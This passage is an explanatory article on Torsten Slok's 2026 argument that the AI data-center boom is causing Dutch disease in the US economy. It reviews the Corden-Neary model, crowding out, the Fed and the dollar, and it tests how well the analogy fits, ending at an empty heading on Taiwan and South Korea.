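# Torsten Slok's claim that the AI boom is giving the US economy "Dutch disease"

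## What did Torsten Slok say in October 2026?

On October 9, 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, wrote that the artificial intelligence (AI) boom is giving the US economy Dutch disease. Economists use this term for the process by which a boom in one sector shrinks others, by bidding away their inputs and by raising domestic costs or the currency's value. It is named after the effects of a natural gas boom in the Netherlands. Slok wrote that AI spending is drawing capital, electricity and workers away from the rest of the economy. He said this hurts housing and cars, and that the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, has trouble countering it because AI companies hardly respond to interest rates.

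Slok made the argument in the Daily Spark, Apollo's daily newsletter on the US economy, inflation and capital markets, which he mostly writes himself. A typical issue is a chart or two and a few sentences ending in a "bottom line". That leaves room to assert a mechanism but very little to test one. He also works at greater length. In 2026 he wrote a paper for a European Central Bank forum, and in August he discussed the danger that AI borrowing poses to the US bond market on a podcast, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*

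### What the hyperscalers are building

This spending comes mainly from the hyperscalers, the companies that build the largest data centers: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. An AI data center is a large, plain building that holds specialized chips, the networking equipment that joins them, and the machinery that cools them. Its power connection may be big enough for a city. The United States had 52 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2025, compared with 28 in China and 17 in Europe, according to charts in *The macro implications of the AI investment boom* (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month as the note.

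Hyperscalers' capital spending, which goes to long-lived assets such as buildings and servers, rose from 0.3% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in 2019 to 1.4% in 2025, Slok (2026) reported in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom*. With GDP at about $30 trillion, the 2025 figure is somewhat more than $400 billion. In October 2026, analysts' consensus forecast was $892 billion for 2026 and $1,131 billion for 2027. In September 2025 it had been $465 billion for 2026 and $495 billion for 2027, so the forecast for 2027 more than doubled in about a year, as Slok and colleagues point out.

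Slok expects AI spending to be about 3% of GDP a year from 2027 to 2029, in line with the consensus. By comparison, the telecom and fiber buildout of the late 1990s peaked at 1.2% in 2000, and the housing boom peaked at 6.6% in 2005. Averaged over the whole boom, AI spending comes to 1.9% of GDP for 2022 to 2029, which is partly a forecast. The same average is 2.3% for the American railroads of 1865 to 1890 and 1.1% for the interstate-era highways.

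These ratios count everything the hyperscalers invest in as AI and compare the companies' worldwide spending with US GDP, even though a data center built in Ireland doesn't draw electricians away from other work in Ohio. Both choices make the ratios too high, while leaving out data centers built by companies outside the group of five makes them lower.

### The note, claim by claim

Apollo published the note as *AI's Insensitivity to Interest Rates Is a Problem for the Fed* and summarized it in one sentence, writing that a "rate-insensitive boom" is triggering Dutch disease by draining capital, power and labor from "vulnerable sectors like housing and autos". Stocktwits, a news site for retail investors, published the fullest public account a day later, titled *AI Boom Is Triggering 'Dutch Disease' In The US Economy*. The claims about company spending, forecasts for 2027 and the Fed's difficulties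 come from that article.

Slok first argues that AI is absorbing capital, electricity and workers at a pace that, in Stocktwits' paraphrase, could leave other parts of the economy struggling to compete for them. In Apollo's own, stronger wording, AI is already draining these resources. In Stocktwits' account, Slok stresses capital and power, for which he sees particularly strong demand, and mentions labor only briefly.

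In the Stocktwits account, the losers are housing and autos, which are under pressure from elevated interest rates. Both sectors are rate-sensitive, meaning their sales or investment fall markedly when borrowing costs rise. The Fed sets the policy rate, which governs overnight lending between banks. Lenders price mortgages, car loans and corporate bonds based on that rate and where they expect it to go. When it rises, the monthly payment on a house or a car goes up and fewer people buy.

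The link between high interest rates and AI is crowding out, which is the fall in other investment when one large borrower or buyer drives up interest rates or input prices. If hyperscalers want to borrow hundreds of billions of dollars, lenders can charge all borrowers higher rates, and a homebuilder whose project made sense at 5% interest may drop it at 7%.

The Fed can produce the same result even if borrowers don't compete for funds in the bond market. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) describes how AI adds demand to an economy that is already at full employment, with inflation above target. A central bank doing its job offsets some of that demand by raising interest rates, which holds back investment in areas like housing. This can happen even if homebuilders lose no workers or electricity to data centers. It matters which route is the main one, because Slok's talk of draining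 power and labor suggests direct competition for inputs, while the pressure he describes on housing and autos comes through borrowing costs.

However, *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, an explainer from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (Horwich, 2026), finds that data center investment pushes rates higher but that lower housing investment offsets this for now. AI may therefore have raised rates less overall than the size of the buildout suggests.

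Slok next claims that the hyperscalers keep spending heavily despite high rates because they are competing to expand their AI capabilities. He bases this on his August 20 observation, in *Why Higher Rates Are Slowing the Economy Less Than in Past Cycles* (2026), that office construction fell soon after the Fed began raising rates in 2022, while data center construction kept surging.

He adds that consensus forecasts of AI capital spending in 2027 have continued to rise, with no clear indication that investors expect the boom to slow next year. The forecasts did rise a great deal, but they still show spending growing more slowly in 2027. In the October consensus, the hyperscalers spend over $400 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, and about $240 billion more in 2027 than in 2026. The yearly increase, which is what adds to GDP growth and puts new strain on supplies, therefore shrinks by almost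 half. Forecasts made a year ago were far too low, however, and these may be too low again.

Investors were also more worried than the analysts' forecasts suggested. About a week after the note, Slok described an ongoing correction in AI assets in Apollo's *Could an AI Reset Expose a Stagflationary Economy?*, with investors lowering their estimates of the cash those assets would generate. Sen (2026), in *Markets and the Fed Are Trying to Cool the AI Boom*, wrote that sentiment had changed in the three weeks before October 20 and expected the boom to be harder to finance in 2027.

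The last part of the note concerns the Fed, as its title promises. Higher rates weigh on housing and autos and have done little to curb AI investment. If AI spending goes on supporting activity and adding to inflation, the Fed will find it harder to cool the whole economy with its one rate, and the rate-sensitive sectors may go on weakening while the AI economy holds up. Slok concludes that rates could stay higher for longer, particularly if the boom remains strong alongside the fiscal boost from the One Big Beautiful Bill, the tax and spending law of July 2025. (He also names what Stocktwits' headline calls "the only durable fix".)

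Apollo's *Significant Fiscal Boost Coming in 2026* cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the law would add 0.9% to growth in 2026, mainly because businesses can deduct capital expenses at once instead of over several years. Those expenses include servers, so part of what Slok counts as a separate push from the government reaches the economy through the same data centers.

### The US economy that month

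Slok was writing about an economy with little slack. Slok (2026) wrote in *The Daily Spark* at the start of November that the policy rate was roughly 4%. Unemployment had been below 5% for 61 straight months through September, three months short of the record set in the 1960s. Consumer prices had risen 3.9% over the year to the second quarter, according to the paper Slok (2026) wrote for the European Central Bank's forum in June. The Fed's 2% target applies to a different index, the price index for personal consumption expenditures, which the same paper reported was up 3.3% excluding food and energy. Consensus forecasts in June had the economy growing at around 2%. By mid-November, Slok (2026) noted in *The Daily Spark*, the Atlanta Fed's running estimate of fourth-quarter growth was 3.5%, above the roughly 2% he thinks the economy can sustain.

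Crowding out is most plausible when inflation is above target and unemployment is low, as in October 2026. Few workers and little industrial capacity were idle then, so building a data center was more likely to draw them away from other businesses.

Investors were asking whether the Fed would raise rates at its meeting at the end of the month. In February, when they were still guessing when the next cut would come, Slok had told them that later in the year they would be talking about the Fed "having to hike" (Fortune, 2026). Three senior Fed officials gave speeches in the ten days before his October note. John Williams of the New York Fed said on September 29 that demand was exceeding supply for goods the AI buildout needs, and that this was starting to raise the prices of other products that use those goods. Vice Chair Philip Jefferson linked the boom to higher core goods prices on October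 1, and Governor Christopher Waller discussed the inflation risk on October 8. According to Sen, all three also played down the odds of an immediate rate rise. On October 13, in an interview published as *AI is an inflation problem, Fed’s Goolsbee says* (Hoffman and Goswami, 2026), Chicago Fed president Austan Goolsbee warned of "spillover" from AI price spikes into unrelated parts of the economy. On inflation, at least, Slok's view was close to that of these Fed officials.

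It is less clear how much of the growth came from AI. Slok calculated in November that AI investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to growth over three quarters, or some 65% of the total. As he notes, these are gross figures that do not subtract imports. Furman used FRB/US, the Fed's model of the economy, and found that the buildout by itself had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Including the rise in share prices that came with the boom brought the total to about 0.6%. He warns that this result comes from one model and is not definitive. The two calculations measure different things, but Furman's is more relevant to a claim about domestic resources, since a chip made in Taiwan uses no American factory workers. Buying the chip still takes capital, however, and American capital is one of the resources Slok says AI is draining.

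### Apollo's interests

Apollo has a financial interest in the AI boom because it lends to and invests in data centers and energy. It also manages money for pension funds, insurers and wealthy individuals who want a share of such deals. Its website, which publishes Slok's *Daily Spark*, lists private investment-grade credit, asset-backed finance, infrastructure and energy transition among the firm's strategies.

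Apollo also sells investments that high interest rates make attractive. In a November 20 note headed "Higher for Longer Makes High-Quality Credit More Attractive", Slok observed that investment-grade corporate bonds were yielding around 6%, while the expected earnings of the S&P 500 companies were about 4.5% of their share prices. For a firm like Apollo, a forecast that rates will stay high is close to a sales argument, and so is a picture of an AI industry that will borrow at almost any interest rate.

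Slok's firm sells credit, so his claims are worth checking against evidence from people who don't, especially the claim that interest rates will stay high. The October note could still be right, and a firm with money in data centers has no obvious reason to say they are harming the economy.

Slok told the economist Laurence Kotlikoff in November that he was, on balance, hopeful about AI. Kotlikoff (2026), in *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI*, found Slok much more optimistic than himself. According to a figure from the same conversation, AI is on track to make up more than half of US net domestic investment (investment beyond what replaces worn-out assets) by 2028. Yet in late October Slok had concluded that AI was bringing "zero financial payoff" outside Big Tech, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*. Both views can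 be right if the gains come later, though the delay hurts the sectors now paying higher rates.

### Earlier versions of the argument

Others had raised this concern before Slok. In August 2025 Neil Dutta, an economist at the research firm Renaissance Macro, warned that data centers could come at the expense of homebuilding despite an existing housing shortage, and that higher electricity bills would leave households with less to spend on other things. Fortune (2025), which reported his remarks, added that homebuilders were pulling back anyway because mortgage rates were high. Separating AI's effect from other causes is still difficult. The Economist made a similar case in September 2025, as did Jennifer Harris, a former economic official in the Biden White House, in The New York Times in 2026.

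Slok had been saying for longer that AI spending responds little to interest rates, which is one half of the argument. His undated Apollo note *Capex Spending on AI Continues to Be a Significant Tailwind*, written when the policy rate was at its highest in decades, says that the appetite for AI makes business investment much less sensitive to interest rates. In February 2026, he put AI first in a chart titled *Three interest rate insensitive engines of growth in 2026*, alongside the revival of American industry and the One Big Beautiful Bill. In the August 20 note he was optimistic, arguing that growth would remain firm because AI spending was largely insensitive to rates.

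In his earlier notes, Slok had said that data center spending doesn't respond to high interest rates. In October he still said so, but by calling the AI boom a "Dutch disease" he added that it hurts other industries, which is a much stronger claim. If data center spending were merely insensitive to interest rates, housing would be just as weak without it. The label "Dutch disease" implies that Americans would be building more houses and buying more cars if the boom had never happened.

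## What is Dutch disease, and how does it work?

In 1959 drillers found natural gas near Slochteren, a village in the northern Dutch province of Groningen. The field turned out to be the largest in Europe. Production began in 1963 and peaked in 1976. Over those years pipelines connected nearly the whole country to Groningen gas, and Dutch exports rose sharply.

The domestic economy was doing less well. In 1977 The Economist coined the term Dutch disease for the contrast between "external health and internal ailments". The economist Max Corden found no earlier use in print than the magazine's issue of November 26 that year, according to a footnote reproduced on the web page *Dutch disease*. In a later account quoted by the economics website Econlib, the magazine said that unemployment had risen from 1.1% in 1970 to 5.1% in 1977 and that corporate investment was tumbling. It blamed the high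 value of the guilder, then the Dutch currency. Foreigners paying for gas increased demand for guilders, which pushed up the currency and made other Dutch products more expensive abroad.

Dutch industry, excluding construction, was already losing about 1% of its jobs a year between 1963 and 1973, according to Kremers (1986), in *De verzoekingen van onze aardgasrijkdom* ("The temptations of our natural gas wealth"). The rate rose to 2.8% a year from 1974 to 1978, then eased to 2.5% from 1979 to 1983. Over those ten years, industry lost almost a quarter of its jobs.

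Economists disagree about how much of this the gas caused. Kremers thinks it was certainly part of the cause. The guilder rose strongly against competitors' currencies until 1980, and exporters at first kept their foreign prices low and accepted thinner margins. In 1977 they could no longer afford to do this and raised their prices, and the Dutch share of world export markets fell by about 10%. High wages had also helped to thin the margins, and gas had helped to raise those wages. Dutch wage setting took account of national productivity, including that of the gas sector, where very few people produced a great deal. The gas sector could therefore push up factory wages without hiring workers away from factories.

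In the World Bank paper *Demystifying Dutch Disease*, Kojo (2014) rejects the gas explanation. The guilder's value, adjusted for inflation at home and abroad, fell from the late 1970s to the mid-1980s, and Kojo blames the growth of welfare benefits, which drove up labor costs. The two accounts overlap, since Kremers reports that the state used its gas income mainly to pay for public jobs and social security. But Kremers also finds that Dutch industry declined in much the same way as industry in countries like Belgium until 1978, by which time The Economist had already named the disease.

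### The model: three sectors and one pool of workers

Corden and Neary (1982), in *Booming Sector and De-Industrialisation in a Small Open Economy*, turned the journalists' observation into a model that most later work starts from. They describe a small country with three sectors: a booming sector (which they label energy), manufacturing, and services. Energy and manufacturing produce traded goods, whose prices depend on world markets. Services are non-traded, which means people buy and sell them only at home, as they do haircuts and houses. The process starts when the energy sector suddenly becomes more profitable.

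When costs rise, a hairdresser can charge more as long as local customers will pay, but a manufacturer that raises its prices loses customers to foreign firms, because the country is too small to affect world prices. Most of the model's results follow from this difference.

In the simplest version of the model, capital can't move between sectors, but workers go wherever pay is highest. All sectors therefore pay the same wage, which adjusts until everyone has a job. The model has no money and trade always balances, so only relative prices matter. The most important is the real exchange rate, the price of a country's goods relative to foreign goods. Corden and Neary measure it as the price of services relative to traded goods. When it rises, exporters and firms competing with imports become less competitive.

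A boom affects the other sectors in two ways. In the resource movement effect, workers become more valuable to the booming sector, which offers higher pay and draws them away from manufacturing and services. In the spending effect, the boom makes the country richer, and people spend part of the extra income on services. Service prices rise, so service firms can also pay more for workers.

Kremers explains that in a country with a fixed exchange rate, the second effect appears as inflation in domestic prices. With a floating rate, the currency rises and traded goods become cheaper at home. Either way, domestic goods become more expensive relative to traded ones.

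### A country with 100 workers

A small numerical example shows how the two effects combine. Let the price of manufactured goods be 1, as world markets dictate. Call the wage w, the price of services p, and the price of the booming sector's product b. Each firm hires until its last worker brings in exactly what that worker costs, and since additional workers add less and less, a higher wage means fewer jobs. Suppose that manufacturers want to employ 40/w people, service firms 55p/w and the booming sector 5b/w. Everyone works, so the three numbers must add up to 100, which gives the wage:

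w = (40 + 55p + 5b) / 100

Before the boom, p, b and the wage all equal 1. Then b triples. This could happen because the world price triples or because a technical improvement lets each worker produce three times as much. Either has the same effect on hiring.

| Situation | Wage | Manufacturing jobs | Service jobs | Booming-sector jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom (b = 1, p = 1) | 1.00 | 40.0 | 55.0 | 5.0 |
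| Boom, service prices unchanged (b = 3, p = 1) | 1.10 | 36.4 | 50.0 | 13.6 |
| Boom and higher service prices (b = 3, p = 1.3) | 1.265 | 31.6 | 56.5 | 11.9 |

Manufacturing loses workers twice. The booming sector bids up the wage by 10% and draws some workers away, and then service firms bid it up further and draw away more. Manufacturers can't pass on the higher wage because the price of their product stays at 1. Corden and Neary call the first loss direct deindustrialization and the second indirect. In this version of the model, if either effect operates, manufacturing must shrink and factory owners' profits must fall.

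Services first lose 5 workers and then gain 6.5. They end up with more workers only because their price rises by 30%. If it rose by 10%, services would employ 52.4 people, fewer than at the start, and manufacturing would employ 34.6. In this example, services would end with as many workers as they started with if their price rose by about 22%.

The example assumes a value for p. In the full model, the price of services rises until supply meets demand, because people have more to spend and because services have lost workers and so produce less. The service sector can either shrink or grow. It would certainly shrink if people spent none of their new income on services, and it would certainly grow if the booming sector employed nobody and so took no workers from it.

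Workers may gain or lose. In the example, their pay rises 26.5% in terms of manufactured goods but falls slightly in terms of services. A worker would have to spend almost nine-tenths of their pay on services to be worse off. Corden and Neary find that, in general, real wages are more likely to fall when the spending effect is strong and when services make up much of what workers buy.

Corden and Neary use "decline" to mean that a sector is smaller than it would have been without the boom. A manufacturing sector that grows 1% a year has Dutch disease if it would have grown 2% without the boom, and one that shrinks may not have it. Kojo warns that when one sector booms, the combined share of the others in GDP has to fall, even if each of them produces as much as before.

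Corden and Neary treat the rise in the real exchange rate as a symptom of the economy adjusting to the boom. People often wrongly see a strong currency as a separate cause of deindustrialization.

The Dutch episode was almost entirely a spending effect. Gas production needed few workers, and the closing of the Limburg coal mines had eliminated more than 50,000 jobs, so Kremers sees no pressure on the labor market from gas production. Even the large early investments, including the pipeline network, never exceeded a few percent of national investment. The gas income was large, and most of it passed through the state budget. It made up 3% of the central government's revenue in 1970–74 and 17% in 1980. Slok's note, by contrast, is about AI pulling resources away from other sectors.

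### Booms without gas, and other variations

The model does not require a natural resource. For most of their paper, Corden and Neary study a boom caused by a one-time improvement in technology. They say their analysis applies equally to Ireland, Japan and Switzerland, where more technologically advanced activities had displaced older industries. In *Dutch Disease*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, Ebrahimzadeh (2017) extends the idea to any large inflow of foreign currency, including foreign aid.

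However, the result depends on the source of the boom and the state of the labor market. If foreign investors pay for the expansion, the booming sector still pulls in workers, but part of the income goes back abroad, which weakens the spending effect. If rigid wages have left many people unemployed, the booming sector can hire them instead of drawing workers from factories, leaving only the spending effect. If a new technology saves so much labor that the booming sector needs fewer workers than before, the resource movement effect reverses, and manufacturing may find it easier to hire.

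Corden and Neary also consider a rise in the price of energy when other industries use it as an input. The higher price directly cuts those industries' profits and lowers their demand for workers. It also reduces national income, which weakens the spending effect and tends to hold down the price of services. Manufacturing has no such offset and shrinks further.

Manufacturing can grow during an energy boom if factories use more capital per worker than service firms do, and capital can move between these two sectors but not into energy. When the energy sector hires workers away, the rest of the economy has the same capital but fewer workers. Production then shifts toward manufacturing because it needs fewer workers for each unit of capital, so the resource movement effect makes manufacturing grow. The spending effect still works against it, so manufacturing could grow or shrink overall. If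 capital can move among all three sectors, Corden and Neary find only a weak presumption that manufacturing will shrink. It is certain to shrink only when its capital per worker lies between those of the other two sectors.

In the short run, before investors have had time to move their money, the theory predicts that a boom always shrinks manufacturing. Over a longer period, the effect depends on the characteristics of each industry, so calling a boom Dutch disease isn't enough to predict whether manufacturing will shrink.

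Corden extended the model in a 1984 survey. Mien and Goujon (2021), in *40 Years of Dutch Disease Literature*, report that he allowed for immigration, whose effect on the real exchange rate is uncertain because it holds down wages but also adds to demand for services. They also note his point that the squeezed sector need not be manufacturing. In a country that exports crops, a boom can shrink farming. Kojo describes the extreme case, in which workers and capital can enter freely from abroad. Service firms can then expand without taking workers from factories, service prices don't rise, and all three sectors grow, so there is no Dutch disease.

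### Why call it a disease?

In Corden and Neary's basic model, the boom makes the country as a whole better off, because it can produce more and workers move to where they are worth more. Factory owners lose, but the gains elsewhere are large enough to compensate them, at least in principle. *Searching for a New Theory of Dutch disease after Corden and Neary*, a critique of the model, points out that the model covers only the boom itself and therefore can't show lasting damage. The critique suggests that "The Dutch Boom to more Welfare" would have been a better title for the 1982 paper. It also quotes another paper from that year, in which Neary wrote that deindustrialization after a boom needs treatment only if the country wants a large manufacturing sector for non-economic reasons, or if something such as rigid wages prevents a smooth adjustment.

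Later economists also worried about losing learning by doing, the improvement in productivity that comes from experience. A company that makes electronics gets better at making them, and other firms pick up some of what it learns. No firm takes this benefit to others into account when it decides how many people to hire. If a boom shrinks the industries where such learning happens, the country may lose future productivity that firms did not consider when hiring.

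*The 'Dutch disease'* (van Wijnbergen, 1984) argues that a boom that reduces production of traded goods today makes the same industries less productive later. It was written with oil producers such as Egypt, Mexico and Indonesia in mind. The countries that developed successfully after the war had all promoted their traded goods sectors aggressively, and technology seemed to advance faster in those sectors than in sheltered ones. In the paper's two-period model, productivity in traded goods in the second period depends on how much of them the country produced in the first. *The narrow moving band, the Dutch disease, and the competitive consequences* (Krugman, 1987) reaches a similar result using a theory of trade in which producers gain an advantage from scale.

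Both results depend on an assumption about where people learn, as Torvik (2001), in *Learning by doing and the Dutch disease*, shows. In simplified form, Torvik's equation for productivity growth in the traded sector is

g = v × m + s × (1 − m)

where m is the share of workers in that sector, v is what their experience contributes, and s is what experience gained in the rest of the economy contributes. Van Wijnbergen and Krugman set s to zero. To continue the example with 100 workers, suppose v is 5% a year and count everyone outside manufacturing in the second term. With 40 workers in manufacturing, its productivity grows 2% a year. With 31.6 it grows about 1.6%, and after ten years it is roughly 4% lower than it would have been. Moving the workers back later doesn't by itself recover the lost years.

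But if s is also 5%, productivity grows by 5% a year wherever people work, so the shift doesn't slow growth. Torvik concludes that when both sectors can learn, and learn from each other, productivity in either may end up higher or lower. In the long run, the real exchange rate even falls, because productivity in services rises relative to that in traded goods.

Kojo doubts the traditional assumption that manufactured exports spread knowledge, calling the evidence "at best, mixed" and pointing to services as a growing source of productivity. This weakens the general case for protecting factories, but particular industries could still lose know-how that is hard to replace. Kremers gives the example of Philips, the Dutch electronics company, arguing that the Netherlands couldn't close it and expect to be up to date in electronics ten years later.

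The Philips example matters mainly because gas runs out. A country needs its old industries back only if the boom ends, and the traded sector must then grow again with whatever skills and equipment it has left. The country can soften this adjustment by investing its windfall abroad, so that investment income replaces the declining gas income. It also spends less at home during the boom, which keeps the real exchange rate lower.

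The Netherlands did little of this. The central government's current spending rose from 26.6% of national income in 1970–74 to 37.4% in 1982, while its investment stayed roughly stable. Households didn't save the money either, since their savings remained at about 10% of national income. The Economist had warned in 1977 that the country would suffer severe after-effects in the next century unless it adjusted gradually. Gylfason (2006), in *The Dutch Disease*, nevertheless judges that the trouble for Dutch industry was short-lived.

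Even a permanent boom can do harm if the adjustment goes badly. *Manufacturing sector resiliency to energy booms* (1990), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes an export boom that raises national wealth but leaves some sectors in a "protracted and costly adjustment process". A steelworker needs time to retrain as a nurse, for example, and may have to move to another city for a new job.

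Rigid wages make this worse. In the Netherlands, pay rose almost automatically with consumer prices, which included the prices of domestic services. In the last row of the table, service prices have risen 30% and the wage 26.5%. If wage agreements tied pay fully to service prices, the wage would be 1.30, and employers would want only 97.3 workers. Almost three people would be unemployed even though the country had just become richer. Manufacturing would employ 30.8, and services would be back at 55, without the jobs they would otherwise have gained.

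### Dutch disease and the resource curse

People often confuse Dutch disease with the resource curse, the idea that countries rich in natural resources tend to develop poorly. According to Mien and Goujon, Richard Auty introduced the term "resource curse" in 1993 to explain why many such countries had failed to achieve high or sustained growth. In an influential 1995 study, Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner found that countries heavily dependent on natural resources tended to grow more slowly. Other economists have extensively criticized their results.

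Economists now usually treat Dutch disease, which shifts workers between sectors, as one of several ways in which the resource curse can operate. Oil revenue may also encourage corruption or help an authoritarian government stay in power. Volatile commodity prices can suddenly leave a state without the money to meet large commitments. Dutch disease and these other problems can reinforce each other, for example when a weak government spends a windfall carelessly and so strengthens the spending effect.

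But a country can have either without the other. Dutch disease changes what an economy produces, but the economy may still grow well. A corrupt government can waste oil money even if the oil industry draws no workers away from factories.

Specialists also use the term loosely. Kojo reviewed 28 World Bank country reports that mentioned Dutch disease and found that only four defined it precisely in its original sense. Eleven gave no definition, and the rest used it for other things, such as unproductive government spending or increased volatility.

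## Does the AI boom fit the definition?

Slok uses the term more precisely than most of the World Bank reports that Kojo reviewed. He identifies a booming sector, the resources it takes and the industries that lose them, so his case can be compared with Corden and Neary's model feature by feature.

| Feature | In the model | In the US AI boom | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the boom | One sector becomes more profitable | Companies invest because they expect profits later | Partial |
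| Resource movement effect | The booming sector outbids others for inputs | Data centers compete for capital, electricity and some workers | Good |
| Spending effect | People spend the new income at home | Shareholders spend part of their gains | Weak |
| Trade | The booming sector exports more | The booming sector imports more | Poor |
| Real exchange rate | Rises | The dollar fell over two years, but may owe some support to AI | Doubtful |
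| Losers | Producers of traded goods | Cars (traded) and housing (non-traded) | Mixed |

A hyperscaler that expects large profits can outbid a homebuilder for an electrician, or a carmaker for a loan. This is the resource movement effect, and the AI boom fits this part of the model well, though the size of the effect is less certain. Angeloni (2026), in *How the AI Boom Could Trigger a New Dutch Disease*, draws a "partial parallel" with the Dutch case, but thinks the technology sector's very low demand for labor limits the boom's effect on the wider economy. Angeloni, a former member of the European Central Bank's Supervisory Board, worries mainly about capital, which Slok also stresses more than labor.

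### Spending before income

The spending effect in the Dutch disease model depends on income from the boom. Groningen gas brought in a great deal of income and needed little investment by national standards. So far the AI boom has needed heavy investment and brought in little of the income hyperscalers hope for. They pay for data centers with borrowed money and profits from their other businesses.

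Shareholders have started spending anyway. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites an estimate by the economists Bigot and Espic that higher share prices accounted for about half of the 2% growth in US consumption in 2025. They assume that people spend about 2.7 cents of each additional dollar of share wealth, so a $1 trillion rise in the stock market would add about $27 billion to household spending. Not all of the rise in share prices is due to AI, but Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT launched.

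Angeloni disagrees, arguing that the gains add little to demand because so few people receive them. He means stakes in AI companies that have not yet listed their shares, and he is probably right about those. But many more people own shares in the listed companies, often through pension funds. The boom therefore has a kind of spending effect, though it could disappear if share prices collapsed, whereas a gas field produces income for as long as it has gas and customers.

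### Where the money goes

Much of the hyperscalers' spending leaves the country. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data center, including $7.5 billion on chips and servers from Taiwan. The US national accounts record $10 billion of additional investment. Because GDP covers only domestic production, statisticians subtract the $7.5 billion of imports, so GDP rises by $2.5 billion.

This is why Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said AI investment contributed "basically zero" to US growth in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI boosted US economy by 'basically zero' in 2025*, computing components make up as much as three-quarters of the cost of a data center, and most of that money goes abroad. The analyst Joseph Politano's estimate was slightly higher, with AI investment contributing 0.2 percentage points of the year's 2.2% growth.

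Furman's calculation for 2026 follows the same pattern on a larger scale. By the third quarter, spending on data centers and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that imports accounted for 75% of this extra spending: close to 90% for computers and 80% for communications equipment, but only about 10% for construction. That leaves roughly 0.3% of GDP for American producers. He adds that the trade data suggest an even higher import share.

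Slok credited AI with 65% of recent growth, but that figure doesn't subtract imports, and he called the net boost "likely somewhat smaller". Econbrowser's chart of similar data shows imports offsetting much of the investment, which suggests that "somewhat" is too mild. But Slok also counts software, much of which is written by American programmers, so Furman's 75% doesn't apply directly to Slok's figure.

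A near-zero contribution to growth doesn't by itself count against Slok's claim, since a country could switch from building houses to building data centers and not grow at all. The share of the spending that goes to imports matters more, because the boom takes fewer workers and less factory space from other American industries than it would if the same money were spent on American goods.

The trade figures fit the model less well. The Netherlands earned so much from gas that its trade balance in other goods could weaken, and Dutch factories lost business as a result. Furman finds that the overall US trade balance has hardly changed, while the deficit in AI goods has surged and the deficit in everything else has shrunk. If American manufacturers outside AI are winning customers from foreign ones, that is the opposite of Dutch disease. But the non-AI deficit may have shrunk only because tariffs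 or weak investment reduced imports, in which case it would not show that those manufacturers are doing well.

### Houses and cars

Housing is the harder of Slok's two examples to fit to the definition, because houses aren't traded internationally. In the example with 100 workers, services ended up with more workers than before the boom. By the same logic, classic Dutch disease could raise both house prices and the number of people building houses.

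In Slok's account, builders put up fewer houses because mortgage rates are high. Crowding out can produce this result, but the basic model can't because it has no money or interest rates.

Cars fit better because they are traded goods, although tariffs give American carmakers some protection from foreign brands. But Slok blames high interest rates for the harm to cars too. A buyer pays the same interest on a loan for a car from Japan as for one from Michigan, so high rates reduce sales of both. Dutch disease raises costs only for factories in the United States, so it would shift sales from the Michigan car to the Japanese one. A fall in total car sales points to interest rates, while an increase in imports' share of sales would point to Dutch disease, unless tariffs or something else caused the increase.

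### The dollar and foreign money

In the usual account of the Dutch case, a stronger currency caused much of the damage. The closest American measure of the model's real exchange rate is the Fed's real broad dollar index, which compares the dollar with the currencies of US trading partners and adjusts for inflation. If the AI boom worked as in the model, it would push this index up.

Angeloni wrote in November 2026 that the dollar had instead fallen over the previous two years, for reasons other than AI. He takes this as evidence that the boom does not affect other industries through the exchange rate. But one dollar index had gained about 1.4% in 2026 by mid-July. *Missing productivity*, a newsletter by seriouslymarvin from around the same time, put the dollar "near multi-decade highs", measured by its inflation-adjusted value against trading partners' currencies. These claims are all compatible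 if the dollar reached a very high level, lost some ground before 2026 and then recovered a little.

A falling dollar doesn't rule out an effect from AI, since it might have fallen further without the boom. Slok made an argument of this kind in July, as reported in Zhitong Finance's *If the AI boom recedes, I'm afraid the dollar will also plummet*. Foreigners' net purchases of US shares over the previous 12 months had reached a record, largely because investors wanted to own AI companies. Most of these investors did not hedge by agreeing to sell dollars later at a fixed rate, which would have largely cancelled the effect of their purchases on the currency. Their purchases therefore supported the dollar, and Slok warned that it would weaken if they stopped.

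Krugman (2026) seems to contradict this in *AI Versus Everything Else*. He wrote on October 6 that balance-of-payments data, which record a country's transactions with the rest of the world, show no sign of a surge in foreign investment.

Both can be right, because share purchases are only one part of the total. Suppose a Norwegian pension fund sells $1 billion of US government bonds and buys $1 billion of shares in an American chip designer. Foreign purchases of US shares rise by $1 billion, but the amount of foreign money in the United States stays the same. The total also stays the same if the fund brings in new money and the American who sold it the shares invests the proceeds in Seoul.

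Once all such transactions cancel out, the net inflow equals the current account deficit, which is roughly what a country pays foreigners for goods, services and income minus what it receives from them. The US deficit was about $1.12 trillion in 2025, or nearly 4% of GDP, but the United States was running large deficits long before the AI boom. According to Malika Sachdeva, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, foreign official institutions used to finance the deficit mainly by buying government bonds, and buyers of technology shares now play a larger part. Furman's finding that the trade balance has hardly moved also suggests that the net inflow has not risen much.

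Share purchases could support the dollar even so. If an investor who doesn't hedge takes the place of one who did, demand for dollars rises although the net inflow is the same. But a dollar strong enough to hurt American exporters should in time widen the trade deficit, and Furman's figures show no such change. (Fund data are weaker evidence for Slok than his own figures. US stock funds took in a record $119.2 billion in one week in June, but Americans invest in those funds too.)

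Slok's July and October arguments are in some tension. The more of the AI boom foreigners finance, the more it hurts exporters by strengthening the dollar, and the less capital it takes from American homebuilders. Krugman points out that large foreign inflows financed the technology boom of the 1990s, and that other investment rose alongside it. Slok's October note is about homebuilders, whom the boom hurts by raising interest rates when Americans finance it. His argument therefore works best if Krugman is right that the foreign money has not come. But then the currency effect, the best-known feature of Dutch disease, should be weak.

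### Taiwan and South Korea

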